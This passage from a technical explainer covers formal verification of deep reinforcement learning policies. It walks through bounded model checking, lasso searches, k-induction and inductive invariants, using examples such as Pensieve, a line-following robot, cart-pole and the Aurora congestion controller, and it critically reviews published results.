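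The number of video pieces left falls at every step, so no state can repeat, and a search for an endless loop would find nothing. The queries therefore check for k bad decisions in a row, starting from the beginning of a video.

| | Good connection | Poor connection |
|---|---|---|
| Video in the buffer | at least 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Past download times | under 4 seconds per piece | over 4 seconds per piece |
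| Bad decision | lowest quality | anything above the lowest quality |
| Answers for k = 2 to 8 | SAT at every depth | UNSAT at every depth |

Solving took a few seconds at k = 2 and roughly an hour at k = 8. Each trace for the good connection describes a video of k + 1 pieces, which lasts 36 seconds at k = 8. The first piece is there from the start, and the network chooses the lowest quality for the other eight.

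Before blaming the policy, an engineer should check whether the connection in the trace was really good, because the property treats a connection as good whenever pieces download in under 4 seconds. Zangooei and colleagues list Pensieve's two lowest bitrates as 300 and 750 kilobits per second. A piece at the lowest quality contains about 1,200 kilobits. If it takes 3.9 seconds to download, the connection carries only about 308 kilobits per second, and a piece at the next quality would take nearly 10 seconds. The lowest quality is then a sensible choice, yet the property counts it as bad. A connection can sustain the next quality only if pieces at the lowest quality arrive in less than 1.6 seconds. Eliyahu and colleagues report that the inputs in their traces did show that a higher quality was possible, so the loose threshold probably doesn't explain their result. Anyone repeating the check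 should still replace 4 seconds with 1.6.

The environment's behavior in the trace also needs checking. A real buffer gains 4 seconds of video with each piece and loses the time spent downloading it, so with one-second downloads it should grow by 3 seconds per step until it is full. The published transition conditions omit this rule. They also omit the link between throughput and download time, so Eliyahu and colleagues held one of the two constant. Replaying a trace in Pensieve's simulator would show whether it is realistic in both respects.

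The result for the poor connection is only modestly reassuring. A violation would need a quality above the lowest at every one of the k steps, so a policy that chose the highest quality seven times out of eight would pass. The violations on the good connection are serious because the network never chooses a better quality at any step.

Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward caused this difference, because it heavily penalises interruptions to playback. They suggest a stronger reward for using the available bandwidth. To deal with a real trace, they also suggest training for longer, adding the trace to the training data, or overriding the network by hand in such situations. They warn that their results depend on how Pensieve was trained.

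Zangooei and colleagues later checked other Pensieve networks for a related weakness, in which a small rise in measured throughput makes the policy lower the quality by three levels or more. In the larger of their two networks, these violations became rarer with training, but a few remained at the end, and some cases that had been safe became unsafe. The check compares single decisions, so it doesn't confirm whiRL's traces, but it also shows Pensieve failing to use available bandwidth.

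### Which inputs force the run

A trace lists every input at every step, although many may have had no effect on the agent's actions. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2023) shows how to find the inputs that mattered. It defines an explanation of a k-step run as a set of inputs, each from a particular step, that forces the agent to take the same k actions whatever values the other inputs have. To test a candidate set, a solver fixes those inputs, leaves the others free within the transition constraints, and looks for a run in which at least one action differs. If the solver returns UNSAT, no such run exists and the set is an explanation.

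The transition constraints can make explanations much shorter. The version of the cart that sees its previous distance p and current distance d brakes if 2p − 3d is positive. In the crash, its readings are (12, 8), (8, 4) and (4, 1), so it coasts once and then brakes twice. Explaining each decision separately requires five readings, two each for the first and second decisions and the current distance for the third. Under the transition constraints, the first two readings determine the whole run, so fixing 12 and 8 is enough. Explanations are more informative when the environment can respond in more than one way, because they then show which of its later responses mattered.

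Bassan and colleagues compared several ways to search for the smallest explanation. One unrolls the whole run into a single query, and another explains each step separately. A third works forwards, freeing inputs one step at a time. The inputs it has already fixed determine the earlier actions, so each query needs only one copy of the network. The last works backwards, looking for sets of inputs at one step that could be changed to alter the action, and discarding changes that no earlier step could lead to. Every explanation must fix at least one input from each remaining set, so the method then computes the smallest set of inputs that does this.

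The table shows the results for 931 runs of agents moving through a grid. Each average covers only the runs that the method solved.

| Search for the smallest explanation | Average time | Average number of inputs | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run in one query | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Each step separately | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% |
| Forwards | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
| Backwards | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

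Explaining each step separately is fast, but it ignores the transitions and doesn't guarantee the smallest set for the whole run. The backwards search is the best choice if the size of the set matters. If the set only needs to have no superfluous inputs, the forwards search is usually enough. It solved 99.7% of the runs, and on average it took about 1 second and returned 18 inputs. The agents were small, with two layers of eight units, so larger policies may take far longer.

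In one eight-step run, five of the 64 input values forced the agent's whole path. They were part of its location information at the first step and a single sensor reading at the sixth. An engineer could start by investigating that sensor reading instead of looking through all 64 values.

For a counterexample, it is often more useful to know which inputs force the violation, regardless of the individual actions. The same method can find them if the query looks for a run that avoids every bad state instead of a run with a different action. The explanation remains valid if the environment is over-approximated, because a set of inputs that forces the violation in every modelled run also forces it in every real run. However, the set may include inputs whose values the real environment would have determined anyway.

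## Which properties can be refuted and which cannot be proved

When the solver returns SAT, an engineer can replay the trace to check whether the violation is real. An UNSAT result comes without a trace and is easy to overinterpret. At depth k, it means that no run of the model violates the property within k steps, but it does not rule out a violation at step k + 1.

### A failure one step further on

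The line-following robot fails on its third decision with a gain of 2.5. Suppose the engineer lowers the gain to 2.01. The next position is then

s′ = s − 2.01s = −1.01s

so each decision takes the robot across the line and adds 1% to its distance. From 1 cm away, the distance after k decisions is 1.01ᵏ cm, which is 2.988 cm for k = 110 and 3.018 cm for k = 111. The robot loses the line at 3 cm, so an engineer who raises the depth one step at a time gets 110 UNSAT answers before the first SAT.

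With a gain of 1.5 and no pushes from the floor, s′ = −0.5s, so the robot's distance from the line halves at every step and it never loses the line. The solver returns UNSAT at every depth, so the search never ends. Up to depth 110, the solver gives identical answers for the two robots. Fixing a very large depth in advance doesn't help, because a gain of 2.001 delays the failure to depth 1,100, and a gain closer to 2 delays it further.

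The engineer can learn more by using a mixed-integer solver to find the largest possible distance at each depth, instead of only checking whether it can exceed 3 cm. With gain 2.01, the largest distances rise slowly (1.01, 1.0201, 1.0303 cm), which is a warning long before they exceed 3 cm at depth 111. With gain 1.5, they fall (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 cm), which suggests that a safety proof exists but does not provide one.

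### What a finite run can settle

One finite run that reaches a bad state refutes a property of the form "the agent never reaches a bad state". Unrolling alone can't prove such a property, because a bad state may always lie one step beyond the last depth checked.

The property "never bad within k steps" is easier to settle, because a single query can prove or refute it. For example, with gain 2.01 the robot keeps the line for its first 100 decisions, and an UNSAT result at depth 100 proves this. The guarantee is useful if someone recentres the robot every 100 decisions. Otherwise it is misleading, because it doesn't cover later decisions.

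An "eventually good" property might require the robot to come within 0.1 cm of the line at some point. The engineer asks the solver for a run in which states s₀ to sₖ are all farther away than that. UNSAT now proves the property for runs of any length, because every run must reach a good state by step k. With gain 1.5, the farthest start gives distances of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 cm, so depth 3 is SAT and depth 4 is UNSAT. The SAT answer at depth 3 does not refute the property, because the run it describes reaches a good state one step later.

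A proof that the agent reaches its goal within k steps assumes that every run can continue for k steps. If a cart crashes and has no next state, the query excludes that run, so the solver may return UNSAT even though the cart never reached its goal.

### Refuting "eventually" with a loop

To refute "eventually good", the solver has to produce an infinite run without a good state. It can do so with a lasso, a finite run that returns to an earlier state and so can repeat for ever. Kazak and colleagues used this query for deep reinforcement learning agents in 2019, and whiRL adopted it. With G for the good states and the states numbered from s₀, it reads

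I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, a₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ) ∧ (sₖ = s₀ ∨ … ∨ sₖ = sₖ₋₁)

where ¬ means "not" and aᵢ = N(sᵢ) as before. The robot with a gain of exactly 2 has such a run. Its next position is −s, so it jumps from 1 to −1 and back to 1, and it never comes near the line. At depth 1 the query is UNSAT, because only a robot on the line stays where it is. At depth 2 it is SAT, with s₂ = s₀.

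Small changes in the gain show how much this method depends on an exact repeat. For starts within 1 cm of the line and the goal of coming within 0.1 cm, the results are:

| Gain | Next position | Does every run reach the goal? | Plain unrolling | Lasso search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5s | yes | proof at depth 4 | no lasso exists |
| 1.99 | −0.99s | yes | proof at depth 230 | no lasso exists |
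| 2 | −s | no | no answer at any depth | refutation at depth 2 |
| 2.01 | −1.01s | no | no answer at any depth | no lasso exists |

With gain 2.01, a robot that starts 0.5 cm from the line moves steadily away from it. The property is false, but neither query can refute it because no position ever repeats. This can also happen when the robot approaches the line. With gain 1.5 and a start between 0.5 and 1 cm, its distance from the line halves at each step but never reaches 0, so "the robot is eventually exactly on the line" is false. No position repeats in this run either, so the lasso query is UNSAT at every depth. Eliyahu and colleagues note in a footnote that bounded model checking can't detect violations that continue for ever without a loop, and they leave these to future work.

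The gap comes from the infinite number of states. Vardi and Wolper proved that if a finite system violates a property about infinite runs, some lasso violates it too. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) points out that this result doesn't directly extend to systems with infinitely many states, and proves a similar result for one class of them, models of fault-tolerant distributed algorithms. Even for these models, an engineer who knows that a lasso exists still doesn't know how long it can be.

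A computer has a finite number of states, so a deterministic run must eventually repeat one. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the robot with gain 1.5 that starts at 1 cm halves its distance 1,074 times, then alternates between the smallest representable positive number and its negative. This cycle makes the run a lasso, but current solvers are unlikely to reach that depth for a real policy network.

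A lasso search must also make sure that the two equal states belong to the same run. The query above does this, but the algorithm printed by Hosseini and colleagues does not. For each step, it computes the set of states that runs can occupy without having reached the goal, and it reports a lasso as soon as the sets for two steps overlap, even if the overlap comes from two different runs. For example, with gain 1.5, a robot that starts at 0.8 is at −0.4 after one decision, and −0.4 is also a permitted start. The algorithm would therefore report at depth 1 that the robot can avoid the goal of 0.1 cm for ever, although every run reaches it by the fourth decision.

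In their pendulum experiment, an agent has to swing a pendulum up from an uncertain starting position. They searched for lassos up to depth 20 with three recurrent policies, and the smallest policy performed worst. For the policy with two recurrent layers, three of the four searches timed out at 10,000 seconds. Any refutation among their results is sound only if their program compares states within one run. They warn that the search needs an exact solver, because ranges computed by bound propagation can overlap even where the true sets of states do not.

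### Adding a deadline

Some systems can't loop because their state contains a counter, such as the number of video pieces left in Pensieve's finite episodes. For these systems, including Pensieve, Eliyahu and colleagues use what they call bounded liveness, where the solver looks only for a run with no good state from step l to step k.

With a deadline, a violation is a finite run, so the solver can find it. If the robot must come within 0.1 cm of the line in ten decisions, the robot with gain 1.5 passes and the robot with gain 2.01 fails, which the lasso search could not establish. The robot with gain 1.99 also fails, although it would reach the goal after at most 230 decisions. The engineer has to decide whether taking that long counts as a fault before choosing the deadline.

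Eliyahu and colleagues place bounded liveness outside both of their classes, since it isn't about infinite runs and a single bad state doesn't violate it. An engineer can turn it into a safety property by adding a counter c to the state. The counter resets to 0 whenever the state is good and otherwise rises by 1, and a state counts as bad if c reaches the limit. For example, "no more than ten steps in a row without a good state" becomes "c never reaches 11", and every method for checking safety properties then applies.

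What an UNSAT result proves also depends on where the bad stretch is allowed to begin. If the query fixes an initial state and covers only steps l to k, a bad stretch of the same length may still begin later. If the query can start from any state, UNSAT rules out such a stretch anywhere in any run. Good states must then keep recurring forever, so the bounded query proves a liveness property.

### No method can settle every case

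Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide bounded properties. Any such property is a finite combination of statements of the form "this linear inequality holds at step i", and mixed-integer programming can decide each statement if piecewise-linear constraints describe the system exactly. They also prove that the problem is undecidable for properties without a bound, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every system in finite time.

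Their proof relies on recurrent networks, which have memory. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, show that an ordinary ReLU network is enough, even when the environment only passes the network's output back as its next input. They start from a two-counter machine, a simple program with numbered lines and two whole-number counters. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 if the counter is above 0, jumps to another line if a counter is 0, or stops. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops.

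The network receives the line number and the two counters and computes their next values, so one decision of the agent executes one line of the program. ReLUs can do this because they can recognise a line number. If n is a whole number, the expression

ReLU(1 − ReLU(n − 5) − ReLU(5 − n))

is 1 for n = 5 and 0 for every other n. If line 5 adds 1 to the first counter, the network adds the value of this expression to that counter. To subtract, it computes ReLU(counter − expression), which never goes below 0. The bad states are those in which the program has reached its stop line. An algorithm that could always decide whether the agent reaches a bad state could therefore also decide whether the program stops, which is impossible. Three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single initial state suffice.

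The counters in this construction can grow without limit, unlike the measurements of most real agents. Problems with bounded values can still be undecidable, because exact fractions between 0 and 1 can also store arbitrarily long numbers. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an earlier undecidability proof by Siegelmann and Sontag for networks whose units never exceed 1. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) describes Korda's result that it is also undecidable whether every run of a linear environment controlled by a ReLU network settles at a target point.

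Given unlimited time, raising the depth one step at a time will find any violation of "never bad". Schilling and Zimmermann show this for a class of environments that includes those switching between several linear rules. Each depth is a decidable problem, so the search eventually reaches a violation however late it occurs. No comparable procedure can confirm every safe system, because running it alongside the search for violations would always settle whether a system is safe, and that problem is undecidable.

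Some agents can still be proved safe. For example, the proof for the robot with gain 1.5 takes one line. But undecidability rules out a method that works for every agent, so an engineer can't know whether a running search will ever finish.

### When a depth is deep enough

A bounded check proves "never bad" if every run ends within k steps. The cart that starts at most 8 metres from the wall has stopped or crashed after nine decisions, so UNSAT at depth 9 covers every run in full. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls such a limit on run length a very strong assumption, since real systems often run for a long time or indefinitely. A time limit used in training doesn't justify the assumption. If training cut off every episode after 500 steps but the deployed agent keeps running, UNSAT at depth 500 covers only its first 500 steps.

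For finite systems, there is a second way to prove a property. In *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues define a completeness threshold as a number such that if no run up to that length violates the property, no run of any length does. For "never bad", they use the number of steps in the shortest path from an initial state to the reachable state that is farthest away, since any reachable bad state must appear within that many steps. For "eventually good", they use the length of the longest run from an initial state that never visits the same state twice, because any longer run must contain a loop.

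The cart is a crude example. With distances from 0 to 8 metres and speeds from 0 to 4, it has 45 states before a crash. A shortest run into the wall never visits a state twice, so it takes at most 45 decisions, and an UNSAT result at depth 45 would prove that the cart never hits the wall. Knowing that the cart never speeds up reduces this bound from 45 to 9.

Counting states rarely gives a usable threshold for larger systems. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* explains that the obvious threshold grows exponentially with the number of bits in the state. A policy that reads 30 single-precision numbers has 960 bits of input, which allows about 10²⁸⁹ combinations. Clarke and colleagues observe that the smallest valid threshold is 0 if the property holds and the length of the shortest counterexample if it doesn't, so finding it is at least as hard as solving the original problem.

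A solver can sometimes find a threshold by searching for a run of k steps in which all states differ. If the answer is UNSAT, no loop-free run is that long, and deeper checks are unnecessary. With continuous states, the answer is usually SAT at every depth. For example, the robot with gain 1.5 moves from 1 cm to −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, and never repeats a position. If its starts lie between 0.5 and 1 cm, each decision also leads to positions that no run could reach in fewer decisions, so the shortest paths have no maximum length either.

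There are exceptions. With gain 2 every run returns to its start after two decisions, and with gain 1 the robot lands on the line at once and stays there. A wider set of initial states can also help. If the robot with gain 1.5 may start anywhere from −1 to 1, every later position is also a permitted start, so checking the initial states is enough. But to know this, the engineer must first show that no run leaves that range, which requires a different kind of proof.

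### From one step to every step

For the robot with gain 1.5, that proof is short:

if |s| < 3, then |s′| = |−0.5s| < 1.5

A robot that has the line therefore still has it after the next decision, and since it starts with the line, it never loses it. The set of positions with |s| < 3 is an inductive invariant that contains no bad state. An engineer can check that the set is invariant with a query that uses only one copy of the network to search for a position with |s| < 3 whose next position has |s′| ≥ 3. An UNSAT result proves the property for every depth. With gain 2.01, the same query returns SAT, for example with s = 2.99 and s′ = −3.0199.

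A set of safe states is not necessarily inductive. Suppose a robot with two possible actions uses gain 1.5 up to 2 cm from the line and gain 3 beyond that. Beyond 2 cm its next position is −2s, so from 2.5 cm it jumps to −5 cm and loses the line. The set |s| < 3 is no longer an invariant, although a robot that starts within 1 cm of the line never reaches 2 cm. The engineer has to find a smaller set, such as |s| ≤ 1, that the robot never leaves once inside.

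k-induction can sometimes avoid this search. As *Beyond k-induction* (2019) explains, it assumes the property for several consecutive states instead of one, which leaves fewer cases to exclude. The base case is an ordinary bounded check of the first k steps from an initial state. The inductive step looks for k safe states in a row, starting anywhere, followed by a bad one. If both queries are UNSAT, the property always holds. For the two-action robot, k = 1 fails because of the jump from 2.5 to −5. With k = 2 the state before the jump needs a safe predecessor, and there is none: from up to 2 cm away the robot moves to within 1 cm, and from farther out it ends up more than 4 cm away. The inductive step is therefore UNSAT. In the version for liveness, the solver looks for k states in a row that are not good, again starting anywhere, and whiRL 2.0 later used it to prove two properties of the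 congestion controller Aurora.

If the inductive step is SAT, its trace may start in a state that no real run reaches, so it does not refute the property. Raising k may not help. Suppose the stronger correction sets in gradually, so that beyond 2 cm the robot's next distance is 1 + 4(|s| − 2). A robot at exactly 2⅓ cm then stays at that distance. A robot that starts slightly farther out crosses back and forth before it loses the line, and it can do so for any number of steps if it starts close enough to 2⅓ cm. The inductive step is therefore SAT for every k, even though no run that starts within 1 cm reaches these distances.

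Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants automatically in two ways. The first search starts from the initial states and keeps adding the states that follow until a step adds nothing new. For the robot with gain 1.5 and starts from −1 to 1, it stops after one step, because all next positions lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For starts from 0.5 to 1, it never stops, because each step adds new positions. The second search starts from every possible state and follows them all forward until only safe states remain. If the robot's positions lie between −10 and 10, they lie between −5 and 5 after one decision and between −2.5 and 2.5 after two. A bounded query can then check the remaining cases, which are the initial states and the first decision from them.

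Invariants can also refute "eventually good", even when there is no lasso. With gain 2.01, a robot that starts at least 0.5 cm from the line moves farther away with each decision. The set |s| ≥ 0.5 is therefore an invariant, and it contains no good states because those lie within 0.1 cm of the line. One initial state in this set is enough to refute the property.

Hosseini and colleagues list which methods can settle which properties. Besides "always" and "eventually", they include two properties that combine conditions. "B until A" requires A to happen at some point and B to hold until then, as in "the robot keeps the line until it docks". "B releases A" requires A to hold up to and including the moment B first happens, or forever if B never happens. If A is keeping the line and B is docking, a robot that always keeps the line but never docks satisfies "B releases A".

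| Property | Unrolling to depth k | Lasso | Inductive invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | can refute | no use | can prove |
| eventually A | can prove | can refute | can refute |
| B until A | can prove or refute | can refute | can refute |
| B releases A | can prove or refute | can refute | can prove |

Each entry means that the method works for some systems, not all. As the first row shows, unrolling can only refute "always", and invariants are the only one of the three methods that can prove it. A bounded model checker therefore needs invariants to prove safety.

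### Keeping a pole balanced for ever

Hosseini and colleagues checked three trained recurrent policies for cart-pole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The property required that, at all times, the pole's tilt stay within a limit and the cart stay within 1 unit of the centre. They limited each search to depth 9 and 10,000 seconds.

| Policy | Tilt limit 4.5° | 6° | 9° | 18° |
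|---|---|---|---|---|
| one layer of 16 units | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| two layers of 16 units | invariant | invariant | invariant | invariant |
| one layer of 32 units | invariant | timeout | stopped at depth 8 | timeout |

The violations took under 3 seconds each to find, and the four proofs for the two-layer policy took between 5 and 12 seconds. A bounded check could have found the same violations, but it could not have produced the proofs at any depth. This is good evidence that invariants can prove properties of trained agents that unrolling cannot.

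The results for the 32-unit policy appear inconsistent. The proof in the first column, which took 41 seconds, shows that the pole never tilts more than 4.5°, so it also never tilts more than 6°, 9° or 18°. Yet two searches in the same row timed out, and the search for 9° stopped early, after about 7,600 seconds, without finding an invariant. Under the rules of the printed algorithm, such a stop means a violation, which would contradict the proof at 4.5°. Either the published table lacks a mark or one of the two results is wrong.

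The proofs for the two-layer policy also need checking before anyone relies on them. The search that starts from every possible state produced three of the four at depth 1. At that depth, the printed algorithm tests only the full state space, which includes states that violate the property, such as a cart 4.8 units from the centre, so the experiment must have used a smaller state space or a different version of the algorithm. The printed formula also limits the tilt in only one direction, which may be a misprint. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in the pole's motion with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proofs cover the original equations only if those approximations enclose the true curves.

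Finding an invariant by hand or by repeated expansion becomes difficult as the number of state variables grows. Marzari and colleagues describe an alternative in which a second neural network learns a safety certificate, such as a barrier function that separates the states an agent can safely occupy from the rest. A solver then has to verify that the certificate does this over the relevant states. They conclude that this approach only shifts the verification problem to the certificate, which is itself a neural network and subject to the same limits on size.

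## A complete check: the Aurora congestion controller

Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over a shared internet link. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained it as an alternative to the usual hand-written rules. The sender doesn't know the link's capacity or how many others are using it. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast delays packets of data in a buffer and, once the buffer is full, causes the link to drop them. Researchers have searched Aurora for violations with whiRL, proved properties of it with whiRL 2.0, and compared its decisions on similar inputs.

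### From network statistics to a sending rate

Aurora divides time into intervals and keeps the sending rate constant within each one. From the receiver's acknowledgements it then computes three statistics:

- the latency gradient, which is how quickly the packets' delay is rising or falling;
- the latency ratio, which is the average delay in this interval divided by the lowest average in any interval so far;
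- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.

A sending ratio of 1 means every packet arrived, and a ratio of 2 means only half did. Jay and colleagues avoided absolute quantities, such as delay in milliseconds, because these differ between links for reasons unrelated to congestion.

Eliyahu and colleagues gave the network statistics from the last ten intervals, 30 inputs in total. In Jay and colleagues' training runs, agents that saw only two intervals eventually earned about as much reward as agents that saw ten. Six inputs might therefore have been enough, and the solver would have had fewer values to consider.

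The network's single output a changes the sending rate x as follows:

x′ = x · (1 + 0.025a) if a ≥ 0

x′ = x / (1 − 0.025a) if a < 0

An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and an output of −1 exactly cancels that increase. Doubling the rate takes about 28 outputs of 1 in a row. A single poor decision does little harm, so most of the properties concern what Aurora does when the same conditions persist.

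The original network has two hidden layers of 32 and 16 tanh units. Eliyahu and colleagues checked the version they had retrained with ReLUs.

### The constraints

Let each v stand for the three statistics of one interval. A state and its successor then have the form

s = (v₁, v₂, …, v₁₀)

s′ = (v₂, v₃, …, v₁₁)

The transition constraint shifts the history by one entry and lets the new entry, v₁₁, take any value within the input bounds. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the network's output determines the sending rate stored in the newest entry, but none of the 30 inputs is a sending rate. By this description, the solver can choose the next statistics regardless of what Aurora has just done. This over-approximates the link's behavior, so a trace may contain responses that no real link would give.

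A run may begin in any state. All four properties assume that, in all ten intervals, the latency gradient lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and the latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01. "Excellent conditions" also require every sending ratio to be exactly 1, and "heavy loss" requires every sending ratio to be at least 2. Heavy loss without delay is typical of a link with a small buffer, which drops excess packets instead of queueing them.

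| Property | Conditions | Requirement | Type | Violating output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | excellent | eventually change the rate | liveness | a = 0 throughout a loop |
| 2 | excellent | eventually raise the rate | liveness | a ≤ 0 throughout a loop |
| 3 | heavy loss | lower the rate at once | safety | a ≥ 0 in one state |
| 4 | heavy loss | eventually lower the rate | liveness | a ≥ 0 throughout a loop |

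Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of limits fairly ad hoc, and the latency limit is strict. When Jay and colleagues tested Aurora on emulated links, packet processing added about 1 millisecond of noise to the delay. On their standard 30-millisecond link, a latency ratio of 1.01 allows only 0.3 milliseconds of extra delay. Averaging over an interval removes some of the noise, but a link that is working perfectly could still fall outside the "excellent" range, and the results for properties 1 and 2 would not apply to it.

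### Why a loop of two states alternates

To refute a liveness property, the solver needs a lasso. For a loop of two states, the run is

s₀ = (v₁, v₂, …, v₁₀), s₁ = (v₂, v₃, …, v₁₁), s₂ = (v₃, v₄, …, v₁₂)

with s₂ = s₀. Comparing the entries one by one gives v₃ = v₁, v₄ = v₂, v₅ = v₃ and so on. All odd-numbered entries are therefore equal, and so are all even-numbered ones. With x for the first kind and y for the second, the two states are

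s₀ = (x, y, x, y, x, y, x, y, x, y)

s₁ = (y, x, y, x, y, x, y, x, y, x)

The solver chooses six numbers instead of 60. Under excellent conditions it chooses four, because both sending ratios are fixed at 1. A loop of three states repeats x, y, z in the same way. For m up to 10, a loop of m states has 3m free numbers.

A loop only requires the network's inputs to repeat. The sending rate is not one of those inputs, so it can fall at every step of the loop. If the rate were part of the state, a steady fall would rule out a loop, just as the falling number of remaining pieces does for Pensieve.

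### What whiRL found

Eliyahu and colleagues ran each query on a single processor thread.

| Property | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no violation for k up to 10 | seconds |
| 2 | violation at k = 2 | seconds |
| 3 | violation at k = 1 | seconds |
| 4 | no violation for k up to 8 | seconds up to k = 3, minutes for 4 to 6, hours for 7 and 8 |
| 4 | no answer for k = 9 and 10 | stopped after 24 hours |

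The violation of property 2 is the most serious. Aurora's inputs show a link without delay or loss, yet it keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum, and stays there. A real link could respond as the trace requires, because slowing down on an idle link causes no delay or loss. The two latency gradients in the loop still need checking, because if both were positive, the delay would grow forever and the latency ratio could not stay below 1.01. If the intervals are of equal length, the two gradients must roughly cancel, but the published constraints do not require this.

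For property 3, the solver returned a history of high and fluctuating losses to which Aurora responds with an output of 0. Because a run may start in any state, the solver could pick this history without showing how Aurora got there. But such histories can occur. If the link's capacity drops to a third of the sending rate, Aurora needs 17 intervals to come down to twice the capacity, even with an output of −1 every time. It can therefore go through ten intervals in a row with a sending ratio of at least 2. The free choice of starting state also means that k = 1 settles this property completely.

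The answer for property 4 rules out loops of up to eight states in which Aurora never reacts to heavy loss, but not longer loops or endless runs without a loop.

The ten UNSAT answers for property 1 are much less reassuring than they look. A policy violates the property only if it outputs exactly 0 at every step, so a policy that keeps lowering its rate forever satisfies it. The trace for property 2 shows this network doing just that. The excellent range is also so narrow that the output of most networks would probably keep the same sign throughout it, so even an untrained network would probably pass.

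This affects how to read a second experiment, in which Eliyahu and colleagues repeated the checks during training. Properties 1 and 4 held after the first of seven training episodes, and the other two never held. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that agents quickly learn to avoid whatever the reward penalises heavily. Property 1 doesn't need this explanation, but it is plausible for property 4, because in Jay and colleagues' reward, losing half of all packets subtracts as much as a throughput of 100 packets per second adds.

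The solving times probably differ because of how tightly each property constrains the inputs. At k = 10, the query for property 1 contains 480 ReLUs and took seconds, while the query for property 4 at k = 9 contains 432 and ran for over 24 hours. The excellent conditions in property 1 leave every input almost fixed, so the solver can settle most ReLU phases from bounds alone. Under the heavy loss in property 4, the sending ratios can take any value from 2 upwards.

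Solvers have also changed since these experiments. In 2024, Lin, He and colleagues published *NN4SysBench*, which includes test problems based on retrained Aurora networks that keep the original tanh units. One group of problems chains several copies of the network to check whether the sender eventually raises its rate after conditions turn from bad to good. Alpha-Beta-CROWN, running on a graphics processor, took an average of 2 to 4 seconds per problem, while Marabou could not process the chained networks. These times are not directly comparable with whiRL's, because the chained problems check the last copy's decision instead of searching for a loop. They show, however, that an engineer no longer has to replace the tanh units before checking several steps. Lin and colleagues warn that a violation in one of their retrained networks does not mean that the original is unsafe.

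### Two proofs and an apparent contradiction

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz used k-induction to prove two liveness properties for runs of any length. Because every state of Aurora is an initial state, their query is the same as whiRL's, except that it doesn't require the run to return to an earlier state.

| Proved property | Depth | Time |
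|---|---|---|
| excellent conditions eventually lead to a higher rate | k = 2 | a few seconds |
| heavy loss eventually leads to a lower rate | k = 5 | about 4.5 hours |

The second proof completes the check of property 4. If heavy loss persists, Aurora lowers its rate at least once in every five decisions, whatever the other traffic does. whiRL took only minutes at k = 5, but it searched only for loops. A loop of five states has 15 free numbers, whereas five successive states without a loop contain 14 sets of statistics, or 42 numbers. The larger search took hours longer but covers every run.

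The guarantee is still modest. A controller that repeated the outputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1 forever would satisfy it, even though its sending rate would grow by 7.7% every five intervals while at least half the packets were being lost.

The first proof seems to contradict whiRL's result for property 2. whiRL's trace contains two successive states with excellent conditions, and Aurora doesn't raise its rate in either. whiRL 2.0 searches for such a pair in its k = 2 query and returns UNSAT, so none exists. The network, the property or the model must therefore have changed between the two checks. A difference in how the two tools count steps can't explain the conflict, because even a single state that leads back to itself would count as a pair.

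In the appendix to the whiRL 2.0 paper, the proved property has the same three conditions on the inputs and requires an output above 0. It limits the latency values by a number ε, but the appendix doesn't give the value of ε. In whiRL, this number was 0.01.

| Possible change | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The proof concerns property 1, "eventually change the rate" | Amir, Schapira and Katz describe both proved properties as ones that whiRL could not verify, which fits properties 1 and 4 but not the refuted property 2 | both the text and the appendix require an increase |
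| The network is different | they describe one hidden layer of 48 units instead of layers of 32 and 16 | they present the set-up as that of the earlier work |
| The model allows fewer histories | an ε below 0.01 would exclude some of the histories that whiRL allowed | they state that the property is the one formulated for whiRL |

The slides for the October 2021 talk on *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties. They show k = 2 beside "eventual increase" and k = 1 beside property 3, the depths at which whiRL refuted those two properties. This favours the first explanation, which would also make all the published results consistent. But k = 2 is also the depth of the disputed proof, so the slides don't settle the question.

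A new network also remains a serious possibility. Amir, Schapira and Katz found that copies of Aurora with similar rewards can behave differently, so retraining alone might have removed the violation. The parameter count would not reveal a change of layout, because a network with 30 inputs and one output has 1,537 parameters with either arrangement of the 48 units.

The publications alone do not resolve the conflict, but *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021) provides the code and original experiments. An engineer could feed the two states from whiRL's trace to the network used in the proof. A positive output for either state would show that the network had changed. If both outputs were 0 or negative and the latency values lay within ε, the proof could not be about an eventual increase. Until someone reports such a test, it would be unwise to cite the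 first proof as evidence that Aurora uses an idle link.

Amir, Schapira and Katz also measured how bad a single decision can be. Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions, so they used the solver to check whether the output could fall below a given value, and narrowed down that value by binary search. The search took a few seconds and produced a bound on the worst decrease. This bound is more informative than a plain SAT answer. If the worst output were −0.1, Aurora would need about 278 intervals to halve its rate, compared with 28 for an output of −1. A similar search finds a level of loss above which Aurora always slows down. They call these bounds invariants, but each one describes a single decision, so none is an inductive invariant.

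### Comparing nearby inputs

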